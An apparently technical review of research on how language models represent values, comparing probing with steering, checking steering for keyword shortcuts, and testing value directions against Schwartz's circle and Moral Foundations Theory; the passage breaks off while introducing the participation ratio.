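Decoding means predicting a property from activations, as a probe does. Accurate decoding shows that the activations contain the information, but not that later layers use it, so changing the activations along a probe's direction may not change the model's behavior.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They ranked autoencoder features by how closely each lined up with the probe's weights, and again by how strongly a small change in the feature would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists had only 12 features in common. The researchers then removed sets of features by subtracting their contributions:

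h′ = h − Σ fᵢdᵢ

Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13 per cent of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1 per cent. Part of the gap between the shared and probe-only features is expected, because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score more than removing the shared ones did, and still changed fewer of the model's answers.

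Steering tests influence directly by adding a direction while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. The best direction for steering need not be the best one for decoding, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They built a series of directions with the formula

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

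where Σ records how activations vary together within each group and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects heavily for this variation, as the probe did for formality, while a very large λ gives back the difference of means (up to its length). The researchers set the strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the direction that worked best for steering was closer to the difference of means than the direction that worked best for decoding. The best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, steering with the best probe had only 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of steering with the difference of means. For sentiment, the two had about the same effect.

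Classification accuracy is therefore a poor reason to choose a direction for steering. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) compared five extraction methods and adopted logistic regression, the kind of probe described above, partly because it classified best. Its probes were trained on climate questions from Stack Exchange, and their F1 score (a measure of accuracy) was only 0.04 lower on climate questions from Yahoo Answers. This suggests that the probes learned more than one site's style. But both sets of questions were about climate, so the probes could still rely on wording specific to that topic.

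A direction that decodes poorly may still influence the model. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) notes that researchers have documented cases in several domains where decoding works but steering fails, and also cases where steering works but decoding fails.

### How steering can succeed through a shortcut

If steering a model towards achievement makes it put "success" in every sentence, a judge may rate its advice as more ambitious even though the advice is the same. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports a similar case in which a small Gemma 3 model, steered towards "evil", first produced loosely related words such as "cold" and "sad", and the larger model judging the outputs counted them as evil. Abootorabi and colleagues point out that testing a single behaviour can't show whether a direction represents a meaning or a shortcut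 of this kind.

To check whether a direction works only by boosting keywords, researchers can look at which words it promotes. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) did this for directions that make a model backtrack, that is, abandon one line of reasoning and try another. The most effective directions did not promote the words that usually signal backtracking, so boosting keywords can't explain their effect. Directions from later layers did promote those words but were worse at producing the behaviour.

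In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering directions from seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average, but steering often moved individual answers opposite to the intended direction. Steering was more effective when the differences between paired activations all pointed in much the same direction. Researchers can check this before they steer.

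### From descriptions of values to decisions

*BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether directions learned from abstract descriptions of values also apply to concrete situations. It covered ten values, from equality, patriotism and curiosity to rest and satiety, in six open models with three to nine billion parameters. For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 related sentences and 400 unrelated ones. A language model explained each sentence in up to 80 words, and GPT-4o scored every word of the explanations from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict these scores from the activations.

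The probes transferred to stories about events and to the reasoning behind decisions. In all six models, texts about a value scored higher on the probe for that value than on probes for the others. This suggests that the probes learned more than the names of the values, since a probe that had learned only the name would do badly on a story that shows curiosity without mentioning it. The training data would have allowed a probe to rely on names, because every relevant sentence contained the name of the value, while an unrelated one might describe wildflowers in a park. The probes could still be tracking the topics that usually go with a value.

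Zhang and colleagues next steered the models along the probe directions while the models read. Steering towards equality made the models more likely to judge that a story concerned equality and to choose the option associated with equality in a dilemma. It had no visible effect when the models judged whether an abstract description was relevant to equality. The average probability of "relevant" stayed near 50 per cent at every steering strength.

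The paper suggests that abstract values serve as stable anchors in the model, but it also mentions a simpler explanation. The models classified nearly all the abstract descriptions as either clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant, so steering had little room to change the answers. If steering adds 1 to the log-odds of an answer, a probability of 50 per cent rises to 73 per cent, but one of 99 per cent rises only to 99.6 per cent. The researchers had excluded stories and dilemmas with such extreme answers, but the answers for the abstract descriptions remained polarised. A fair test would need abstract descriptions that are as hard for the models to classify as the stories and dilemmas.

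The dilemmas are the most relevant evidence about values as priorities, because recognising that a story is about equality is closer to knowing about a value than to acting on it.

### Default values and prompted values

A model may express a value by default or because it was prompted to. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) extracted separate directions for the two cases. They gave models 26,334 real user queries related to Schwartz's values, and GPT-4o-mini sorted the responses by whether they expressed a given value. The difference of means between the two groups gave the default direction. Repeating the procedure with a prompt such as "You value Stimulation" gave the prompted direction.

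The two directions overlapped, so the researchers also isolated the part of each that the other lacked. If p is the prompted direction and d the default one, the prompted-only part is

p − ((p · d) / (d · d)) d

which is at right angles to d. Swapping p and d gives the default-only part. The table shows how much steering Qwen2.5-7B along each direction raised its scores for the intended value, averaged over ten values and five languages.

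| Direction | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Default only | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted only | +1.62 | +0.52 |

The prompted-only part was far stronger than the default-only part on the questionnaire, but the two were about equal when the model answered in its own words. The prompted-only part also made the answers repetitive. With achievement, for instance, the model kept using "achieve", "excellence" and "goal".

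Han and colleagues suspected that this part had more to do with following instructions than with values. For each value, they subtracted the default direction from the prompted one. The ten differences pointed in fairly similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.48. Steering the model along their average raised its score for a value when the prompt said it held that value, and lowered the score when the prompt said it did not. A direction for the value itself should have raised the score in both cases. The same direction also made models more likely to follow instructions they would normally refuse.

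Directions extracted from prompted answers therefore share a component for following instructions, which is another reason to subtract the average of all the directions before measuring angles. The default directions may partly reflect topic, because they come from sorting answers to different queries. If most questions about careers produce answers that express achievement, the achievement direction will partly be a career direction.

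### Moral good and other kinds of good

If a model itself confuses two kinds of value, better texts can't remove the confusion. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) investigated whether models separate moral goodness from good grammar and from monetary worth. The study took 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, and described each with four levels of grammatical error. Every action appeared at every level, so a sentence's grammar gave no clue to its morality. Ratings of morality and grammar correlated at 0.05 for people, 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B. On a scale from −10 to 10, the Qwen model rated the grammar of an error-free sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77.

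The influence was mainly one-way. The Qwen model's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's, and the errors barely affected them.

A second set of sentences placed the same actions near cheap or expensive objects, such as watches. Moral content affected ratings of economic value in more models, including GPT-5.4 nano, whose moral and economic ratings correlated at 0.46. The baseline for economic value was retail price, not human ratings, so it is less clear that people would have done better.

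To see whether the confusion was also present in the activations, Cho and colleagues computed a direction for each kind of good by the difference of means. The moral direction, for example, came from 48 virtuous and 48 harmful actions. At one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' positions along the moral and grammatical directions correlated at 0.75. The researchers then reversed the moral component of the activations while the model rated grammar and price:

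h′ = h − 2(h · v)v

Here v is the moral direction, scaled to length 1. Subtracting (h · v)v once would remove the moral component, and subtracting it twice flips its sign. After the flip, the model's grammar ratings became more accurate, and the correlation between its economic ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, so the moral component had evidently been interfering with these judgements. The flip did not affect ratings of unrelated properties such as the size of animals, and separate checks ruled out sentiment as the explanation for the link between moral and economic ratings. Removing the component without flipping it did not work reliably, and the researchers could not determine why.

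Some models, including GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Qwen3 32B, distinguished morality from grammar almost as well as people did. Parameter count had almost no relation to how much a model confused the two, but models from the same family tended to be similar.

### Moral content, judgement or a cue word

A direction that separates virtuous from harmful actions might instead represent approval of any kind. Liga and colleagues designed their study to distinguish such possibilities. A prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has moral content, calls for a judgement of someone's conduct and contains the word "morally". A component that affects the answer could be responding to any of the three.

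The researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differed by only a few words. One moral pair contrasts comforting a crying child with mocking one. Other pairs involve prudence (inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip), manners, taste or the use of evidence, and some merely describe good and bad circumstances. Five annotators, who did not know the intended categories, rated the pairs, and 227 pairs passed. The researchers presented each pair with and without the word "morally" to 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

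They first examined attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. To measure a head's effect, they replaced its output on the worse phrase with its output on the better phrase and recorded how much the answer changed. In each model, they selected ten heads that had stood out on an earlier set of moral prompts. These heads turned out to serve evaluation in general. They accounted for about the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms, with a ratio of 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. With the cue word present, disabling them weakened the preference for the better phrase by a median of 23 per cent on moral pairs and 28 per cent on pairs about other norms.

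The autoencoder features, by contrast, mostly detected the word "morally". When a prompt ended in "is morally", features that had separated moral from neutral prompts were 70 to 99 per cent as active on descriptive phrases as on moral ones. They responded strongly even to a prompt about the harvest after steady rain. Without the cue word, they were nearly inactive on moral phrases too.

Liga and colleagues also computed directions by subtracting the average activations for unacceptable phrases from those for acceptable ones. The direction from moral pairs was close to the one from other norms, with cosine similarities between 0.72 and 0.94. Adding the direction from other norms made all 14 models judge moral, non-moral and purely descriptive phrases more favourably.

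The models could still tell the standards apart. When they completed "is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the annotators' chosen standard 81 to 92 per cent of the time. In seven of eight smaller models, removing the direction that carried this information weakened moral preferences by 2 to 11 per cent and other preferences less or not at all. The models therefore have a specifically moral component, but it has a small effect compared with the shared mechanism.

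These results apply mainly to judgements expressed in words such as "good" and "wrong". In at most half of the models, disabling the ten heads affected choices between two labelled options more than disabling any of the random sets of heads did. Most studies of value priorities measure something closer to these choices, so shared components may matter less in what they measure.

The study also helps explain Value Entanglement, since a contrast between virtuous and harmful actions is likely to capture approval as well as morality. Similarly, contrasting fair conduct with unfair, and loyal conduct with disloyal, adds approval to both the fairness and loyalty directions. Contrasting fair conduct with conduct that is good in some other way, such as prudent or polite, would remove much of this shared approval.

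### The "value axis"

In reinforcement learning, "value" means the reward that an agent can expect from its current position. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for value in this sense in Qwen3-8B. They used 300 synthetic conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and learns after each attempt only whether it succeeded. Once the player has worked out the rule, its next paragraph contains a point at which it meets the requirement. For each conversation, the researchers subtracted the average activation before that point from the average after it, and then averaged the results:

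v = average over conversations of (mean activation after − mean activation before)

The resulting axis tracked whether the model expected to succeed. Activations along it were higher when the model said its answer to a maths problem was correct, and lower when it was about to backtrack. Steering upwards reduced backtracking and explanatory comments in code, and steering downwards increased both. Among real user prompts, precise requests to extract data scored high and questions about whether Taiwan is part of China scored low.

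Jiang and colleagues conclude that an axis of this kind reflects a model's confidence in its own course, not how desirable it finds an option. A burglar and a locksmith who were both making good progress with a lock would both score high on it, despite their different aims. The researchers did find some connection with preferences. When they trained models to pick a particular word from a list, the models' activations tended to rise along the axis after they had chosen it. But raising activations along the axis on a word in the user's list did not make the models choose that word more often.

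## Comparing the arrangement of value directions with human value theories

Once researchers have directions for many values, they can measure the angle between every pair and check whether the angles resemble the pattern a psychological theory predicts. Abootorabi and colleagues compared the angles with the Schwartz circle and found a partial match. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) looked for the two groups of values that Moral Foundations Theory predicts and found no evidence of them.

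### Twenty values around a circle

Abootorabi and colleagues assembled 26,428 items for the 20 values, each a question with a value-laden and a neutral answer. Nearly all came from Touché23-ValueEval, a set of 9,324 arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with the values behind them. The researchers turned an argument's conclusion into a question and used the supporting premise as the value-laden answer. A language model then wrote the neutral answer, for example by objecting to the cost. In a manual check of 100 generated answers, 89 were valid.

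For each value, the researchers drew 200 items and extracted a direction v from a layer at which the two kinds of answer were easy to tell apart. They then subtracted the average of the 20 directions, v̄, to remove what all of them shared, and scaled the result to length 1:

u = (v − v̄) / |v − v̄|

Schwartz's theory gives an order but no cosines. The researchers supplied these by spacing the 20 values evenly around the circle, 18° apart. If two values are k steps apart by the shorter route, their predicted cosine is

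T = cos(18° × k)

| Pair of values | Steps | Angle | Predicted cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement and dominance (a form of power) | 1 | 18° | 0.95 |
| Achievement and the security of society | 5 | 90° | 0 |
| Achievement and dependability (a form of benevolence) | 10 | 180° | −1 |

Twenty values make 190 pairs. The researchers ranked the pairs by measured cosine and by predicted cosine, then correlated the two rankings. This correlation depends only on the order of the pairs, so a model could score a perfect 1 even if its cosines were all much closer to zero than the predicted ones.

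### Directions from activations and directions from training

The study compared seven steering methods. Four work from the activations. CAA is the difference of means, SAS computes a similar difference from the features of a sparse autoencoder, SphericalSteer rotates activations towards the difference of means, and ODESteer moves them in small steps along a path determined by a classifier. The other three, OPT, BiPO and COLD-Steer, use the model's outputs to search for any change to the activations that makes the model favour the value-laden answer. Some methods don't produce a single vector, so the researchers represented each one by the average change it made to the activations.

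The table gives the rank correlation with the Schwartz circle, then the gain in accuracy, which is the percentage-point increase in how often the steered model chose the value-laden answer.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B base | Qwen3.5-9B instruct | Llama 3.1 8B base | Gain, Qwen base | Gain, Llama base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
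| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| No steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | | |

The last row averages the activations for value-laden answers without subtracting those for neutral answers, so some of the circle is visible before any steering. Subtracting the neutral activations makes the circle clearer, but directions trained on outputs show less of it than the raw activations do.

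Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that the output-trained methods steer about as well as the others but do so through shortcuts. That fits the Qwen results, but on Llama the output-trained methods were less effective, gaining only 6.0 to 7.5 points while the three best activation-based methods gained at least 17.6. Weak steering can't be the whole explanation, though, because ODESteer gained only 6.6 points on Llama and still reached a correlation of 0.31.

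The test items may allow a shortcut, because people wrote most of the value-laden answers and a language model wrote the neutral ones, which were also slightly longer (26.8 tokens on average, against 22.2). A direction that only favoured short, human-sounding answers would raise accuracy for all 20 values. Subtracting the average direction would then remove this shortcut and leave mostly noise. The difference of means includes the same shortcut, along with everything else that separates the two sets of answers. When the researchers had a language model paraphrase the questions and both answers, CAA and SAS kept correlations of 0.39 to 0.49 on the two models, so surface wording does not explain their results.

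### What the p-values leave out

The study reports a p-value below 10⁻¹³ for the correlation of 0.51, based on a standard test that treats the 190 pairs as independent observations. But the pairs all come from the same 20 directions, and each direction appears in 19 pairs. For example, a bad estimate of the direction for hedonism would distort 19 of the cosines.

Shuffling the value names would avoid this problem. The analyst keeps the measured cosines, reassigns the 20 names at random, and recomputes the correlation, repeating this several thousand times to see how often random names give a correlation at least as strong as the real names do. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) uses a similar control for software that detects values in text, comparing Schwartz's order with a random order of the same values on the same circle.

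The correlation of 0.51 would almost certainly pass a test that randomly shuffles the value names. Even if the model's directions formed a perfect circle, which makes chance matches more likely than a shapeless scatter does, fewer than one shuffle in a thousand would reach 0.5, by a rough calculation. That is good evidence of a match, though much weaker than a p-value of 10⁻¹³ would be.

A shuffling test shows only whether the directions are related to Schwartz's order. A model could pass if its directions formed a few clusters of related values but no circle, or if they inherited the order from the crowdworkers' labels. The 9,324 arguments produced 25,517 items, so each argument was used for nearly three values on average. If crowdworkers often labelled the same argument with both "caring" and "concern for all people", the two directions come partly from the same texts and will look similar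 whether or not the model connects the two values.

The researchers tested this on a subset that favoured arguments with a single label. CAA's correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.32 on Qwen and from 0.50 to 0.43 on Llama. The correlation for unsteered activations also fell, to about 0.12 on both models, so some of the decline may reflect the change in texts. Only about half of the arguments in the subset had a single label, so shared arguments could still account for part of the remaining correlation. Computing the directions from entirely separate arguments would show whether they do.

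Shuffling names doesn't show how much a score depends on the particular texts, so comparing methods requires another test. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 200 new items per value, SAS fell from 0.51 to 0.45 on Qwen, and OPT rose from −0.05 to 0.10 on Llama. SAS's lead of 0.05 over CAA on Qwen is therefore too small to mean much, but the gap between CAA or SAS and the output-trained methods is much larger than these changes.

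### Whether steering one value moves its neighbours

If the circle describes how a model's values are connected, steering towards achievement should also make the model favour power more and benevolence less. Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each value in turn and recorded how accuracy changed for the other 19, which gives 380 results per method. Some directions strongly affect every value, and some values are easy to raise with any direction, so the researchers subtracted the average for each steered value and each affected value to leave the part of each effect that depends on the particular pair.

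They then grouped the results by distance around the circle, from one step to ten, and tested whether the average effect declined with distance. A score of 1 means it fell at every step. On Qwen, the activation-based methods scored 0.33 to 0.83 and the output-trained ones scored 0.08 to 0.20. On Llama, the activation-based methods scored 0.43 to 0.99 and the output-trained ones scored below zero. This gives engineers who care about side effects a reason to prefer activation-based methods, even where the gain for the target value is the same.

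The study also claims that resemblance to the circle predicts these side effects better than accuracy on the target value does. The two correlations are 0.84 and 0.78, from 14 combinations of method and model, which is far too few to tell such similar numbers apart. Shared arguments are a problem here too, because if one argument helped define the direction for caring and also appeared in the test for concern, some of the spillover would come from the labels.

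Side effects can also be studied without access to activations. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, used prompts containing two to eight examples to push four models towards security or away from power, hedonism or stimulation. They recorded how each model's support for ten values changed in many everyday scenes, then correlated the changes. Changes in security, conformity and tradition, which sit together on the circle, often correlated most strongly with changes in the other values.

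Chen and Shen take this as evidence that the changes recover the Schwartz circle. But their score for a value adds up the strength of all its links, regardless of which values they lead to or whether they are positive or negative. The theory specifically predicts that neighbouring values rise together and opposing values move in opposite directions. Strong links often joined values far apart on the circle, which fits the theory only where the links are negative.

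### Larger models and instruction tuning

The researchers ran CAA on the widest range of models, and its correlation with the circle rose with model size in every family they tested at several sizes.

| Family | Correlation at each size |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.25 (0.8B), 0.34 (2B), 0.41 (4B), 0.46 (9B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.24 (7B), 0.31 (14B), 0.33 (32B) |
| Gemma 3 | 0.13 (1B), 0.30 (4B), 0.41 (12B) |

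SphericalSteer showed the same rise in both Qwen families, but unsteered activations showed no steady trend. Abootorabi and colleagues infer that larger models develop a richer representation of values that is closer to the theory. As with the convergence of utilities, less noise could also explain the rise, because larger models might yield cleaner directions from the same 200 items. To separate the two explanations, researchers could extract each direction twice from different items and check whether the two versions agree more closely in larger models.

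Size matters less across families. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.38, slightly below Qwen3.5-4B at 0.41, although it has almost eight times as many parameters and is among the strongest open models. A difference of 0.03 doesn't prove that the smaller model is ahead, but it shows that a much larger and more capable model need not have a more human-like arrangement. Comparisons between families are rough in any case, since the study reports 0.37 for CAA on Llama 3.1 8B in its comparison of models and 0.50 in its comparison of methods.

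Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant, was associated with lower correlations for all seven methods on Qwen3.5-9B. With SAS, the rank correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.33, but the gap in average cosine between values of the same family and values from opposing groups stayed at 0.39. The broad oppositions therefore remained under SAS, while the finer order became less distinct. With CAA, both the rank correlation and the gap fell.

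These results come from a single pair of models, and Qwen may be unusual. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models with their tuned versions. They measured how well a direction for each of five moral foundations separated moral texts from texts about mere social conventions, in units of the spread within each group. After tuning, separation fell for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.09 to 0.34. It rose by 0.35 for care in Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.25 for sanctity in Mistral 7B, and changed little in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tuned models, because it uses the layer where each base model did best. It also doesn't measure arrangement, since two directions can each become clearer while the angle between them stays the same. Still, the results make it risky to assume that tuning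 affects every family as it affected Qwen.

Tuned models can still show a circle. For each of ten values in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Han and colleagues took the component that the default and prompted directions share. When they projected the ten components onto the two dimensions that captured most of the variation, the values clustered by Schwartz's four larger groups. A Procrustes comparison with the theoretical circle gave an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7 for the groups, and the arrangement of the ten separate values matched the circle better than random baselines did. This finding rules out a complete loss of the circle during tuning, but not a weakening, because they did not measure the change from a base model.

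### Six moral foundations

Reblitz-Richardson trained six linear probes on base models from the research institute Ai2, one each for the moral foundations of care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each probe's training data consisted of 32 pairs of sentences, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated from hand-written examples. Each pair contained a sentence about the foundation and a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic.

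Sixty-four sentences are very little data for a probe with 2,049 parameters, because many different directions can sort them correctly. To see how much the directions depended on the sample, Reblitz-Richardson retrained each probe on 200 resampled sets. In the later layers of the smallest model, the new directions had an average cosine above 0.8 with the original one in all but one case, so they are stable enough to compare their angles.

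The angles could have shown that the model lumps all moral content together, in which case the cosines would be near 1, or that it treats the foundations as unrelated, with cosines near 0. In OLMo-2 1B, the average at a typical layer was 0.26, and every pair was positive. The foundations were distinct but had something in common. (The directions also spanned five dimensions, but that is the most that six directions can span once their average has been subtracted.)

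Probes can have a positive average cosine just because they share the same neutral texts. Reblitz-Richardson built six probes for non-moral concepts, including tense, topic and sentiment, and contrasted each with the same 40 neutral statements. Their average cosine was 0.53, because all six directions pointed away from the same texts. When each concept had its own matched neutral sentences, the average was 0.013. The moral foundations also had their own matched sentences, so their average of 0.26 is not a product of the neutral texts.

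It is less clear that the common component is moral. Reblitz-Richardson notes that moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and the study has no matched set of emotional but non-moral sentences to test whether emotion explains the component. The non-moral concepts used for comparison are also largely unrelated, while the six foundations all belong to one domain. Six concepts from a single non-moral domain, such as emotions or branches of medicine, might share a component too, so they would be a better control.

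The pattern changed little with size or architecture. Across layers, the average cosine ranged from 0.22 to 0.27 in the 1B model, from 0.19 to 0.24 in OLMo-2 7B, and from 0.22 to 0.29 in OLMoE-1B-7B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers sends a token through only eight of 64 small networks, so about 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters are active at a time.

The mixture-of-experts model appeared slightly more fragile than the 1B model. Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations until the probes' accuracy fell below 60 per cent. When the noise was scaled to the size of each model's activations, the 1B model withstood about 1.2 times as much as the mixture-of-experts model. The ratio was about 2.3 with unscaled noise, which disturbs the mixture-of-experts model more because its activations are smaller.

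The directions for the six foundations also matched less well when computed from other people's texts. Reblitz-Richardson computed new directions in the 7B model from 30 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes, short scenarios written and tested by psychologists. For each foundation, the old and new directions had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21. Some of this mismatch must be noise, because there were only five vignettes per foundation. Even so, a direction for "care" computed from one set of sentences is a poor guide to the direction computed from another, so claims about the angles between foundations apply mainly to the texts that produced them.

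### Directions for moral dilemmas

Reblitz-Richardson then tested whether the model represents a dilemma as a combination of the two foundations that conflict in it. The test used 20 dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one that sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would prolong the patient's agony by hours. For each pair, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to distinguish the dilemmas from neutral texts.

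Two foundation directions define a plane. The share of a dilemma direction d that lies in the plane is

S = |projection of d onto the plane|²

where d has length 1. S is 1 if the direction is entirely a mixture of the two foundations and 0 if it has nothing to do with them. At the best layer for each pair, the average was 0.118 in the 1B model, against 0.044 for planes made from two foundations that the dilemma did not involve. The 7B model gave 0.090 and 0.032, and the mixture-of-experts model 0.118 and 0.045. Dilemmas with a foundation in common also had more similar directions than other dilemmas. Their average cosine at one layer was 0.273, against 0.196, and shuffling the labels almost never produced so large a difference.

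The foundations thus account for about 12 per cent of the average dilemma direction. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the other 88 per cent represents the conflict itself, and that the model holds both claims in tension before any choice. Writing style and random error could explain it more simply. The dilemmas are small stories, while the sentences about single foundations are plain statements, and Reblitz-Richardson's own analysis attributes the separate clusters of the two kinds of direction to this difference. Each dilemma probe also had only 16 training pairs, and random error in 2,048 dimensions falls almost entirely outside any given plane. Testing stories in the same style but without a conflict would show how much of the remainder is specific to dilemmas.

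### Why the studies seem to disagree about moral groups

Moral Foundations Theory predicts that foundations that protect individuals, such as care and fairness, will resemble one another more than they resemble those that bind groups together, such as loyalty and authority. Abootorabi and colleagues tested this on a smaller scale alongside their main study, subtracting the average cosine between the two groups from the average cosine within them. The four activation-based methods gave gaps of 0.04 to 0.10 on both Qwen and Llama, and the output-trained methods gave −0.03 to 0.03. Reblitz-Richardson found no such grouping at any layer of any model.

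Neither study could have established the point statistically. Six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways. The predicted division therefore has a one in ten chance of fitting best by luck, so Reblitz-Richardson's test could never give a p-value below 0.10. The observed values were 0.30 or higher. Abootorabi and colleagues divided their foundations into groups of two and four. There are 15 ways to do this, so the lowest possible p-value would have been about 0.07, but they report no p-value. The agreement of four methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four used the same texts.

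The studies also tested different versions of the theory. Reblitz-Richardson grouped liberty with care and fairness, while Abootorabi and colleagues used the revised theory, which has no liberty foundation and groups only the equality half of fairness with care. Reblitz-Richardson's published cosines for one layer of the 1B model show how much this difference can matter.

| Foundations | Average within groups | Average between groups | Gap |
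|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.265 | 0.260 | 0.005 |
| Without liberty | 0.283 | 0.242 | 0.041 |

In this layer, the liberty direction is closer to loyalty and authority than to care or fairness. Without liberty, the gap is about as large as the smallest one Abootorabi and colleagues found. This is an after-the-fact calculation from a single layer, and it isn't enough to support the theory. The predicted division ranks second among the ten ways to split the remaining five foundations into a pair and a group of three, just behind one that pairs care with sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson found the same pairing at 10 of the model's 16 layers and suggests that both foundations concern protecting something vulnerable.

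The choice of texts may explain some of the remaining difference between the two studies. Abootorabi and colleagues started from real Reddit posts, where loyalty and authority may often appear together in political arguments. Reblitz-Richardson used matched sentences, which were meant to remove differences of topic. The use of probes is a less likely cause, since directions from differences of means did not recover the predicted groups either. The two studies are compatible with a weak tendency towards the predicted grouping that depends on the texts and on which group liberty is assigned to. A proper test would need more than six values, because more sentences would make the cosines more precise but would not add new ways to divide the foundations.

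### Whether a human template is the right standard

Human theories are useful to test against because researchers can state their predictions before looking at a model, which matters because almost any set of 20 directions will contain some pattern that seems meaningful afterwards. Language models also learn from human writing, so it is reasonable to expect them to pick up some of its structure. And users bring human expectations. Someone who asks an assistant to be more ambitious might foresee it becoming more competitive, but would be surprised if it became more devout. The steering results give this argument some support, since directions that resembled the circle tended to have the side effects that the circle predicts.

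However, the circle describes how priorities vary across a population. Schwartz's theory does not imply that one person's brain, let alone one model's activations, should contain it. The evenly spaced version is also an idealization. Few of Schwartz's own samples reproduced the full order of the values, so human data would not score 1 either. Without a human score from the same procedure, it is unclear whether 0.51 is low or close to the most that could be expected. Moral Foundations Theory is an even less reliable standard because it fits some human data poorly, so if a model fails to match it, the theory may be wrong.

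There is also some evidence that a model's own value structure can be a better guide to steering than human value theories. Abootorabi and colleagues cite Kang and colleagues (2025), who mapped how changes in one value affect others in language models. The maps differed from the human ones, but using them to choose how to steer led to fewer side effects.

It may not be desirable for a model's values to be arranged like people's. Achievement conflicts with benevolence in people because their own ambitions compete with helping others. An assistant that helps someone win a promotion has no career of its own, and its users would presumably not want it to become less caring when it encourages ambition. If instruction tuning weakens the opposition between these values, the model's score against the circle will fall, although the change might be an improvement. A reader can't tell from the score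 alone whether this has happened or the model's values have become disorganized.

The human theories are therefore more useful as hypotheses about a model than as a measure of its quality. Engineers who want to predict the side effects of steering could make two sets of predictions, one from the circle and one from the angles measured in the model, and test both on values they did not use to choose between them. If the measured angles predict better, engineers should rely on those, even if the arrangement they give looks little like a circle.

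## How many dimensions values occupy

Schwartz's circle fits on a flat page, but the 20 value directions that Abootorabi and colleagues compared with it could span up to 19 dimensions. The number matters because values with few dimensions should be easier to learn, steer and compare. However, people who call values "low-dimensional" may mean any of three things:

- Few components: a handful of underlying scores account for most of the variation among the items studied.
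- Few controls: changing a model's activations along a few directions is enough to change its behaviour.
- Short description: it takes little information to explain the values to someone who doesn't already know them.

Controlling one property of something can take fewer dimensions than describing the whole thing. For example, a volume knob controls the loudness of a recorded symphony with a single number, but nobody could reconstruct the symphony from the knob's position.

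### Principal component analysis

Researchers usually use principal component analysis (PCA) to look for a few components. Suppose four models each rate the importance of fairness and of care from 0 to 10.

| Model | Fairness | Care |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 6 |

Both columns average 5, and subtracting 5 from every rating leaves (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The average square in each column is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5, and the average product of the two columns is (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4. The covariance matrix therefore has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5).

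PCA then finds the directions that this matrix stretches without turning. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), so the variance along that direction is 9. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so the variance there is 1. The first component, which is high when a model rates both values highly, accounts for 90 per cent of the variation. A researcher could replace each pair of ratings with its average and lose only 10 per cent of the variation, but that 10 per cent is the entire difference between C, which rates fairness higher, and D, which rates care higher.

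The participation ratio turns such shares into an effective number of dimensions:

D = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

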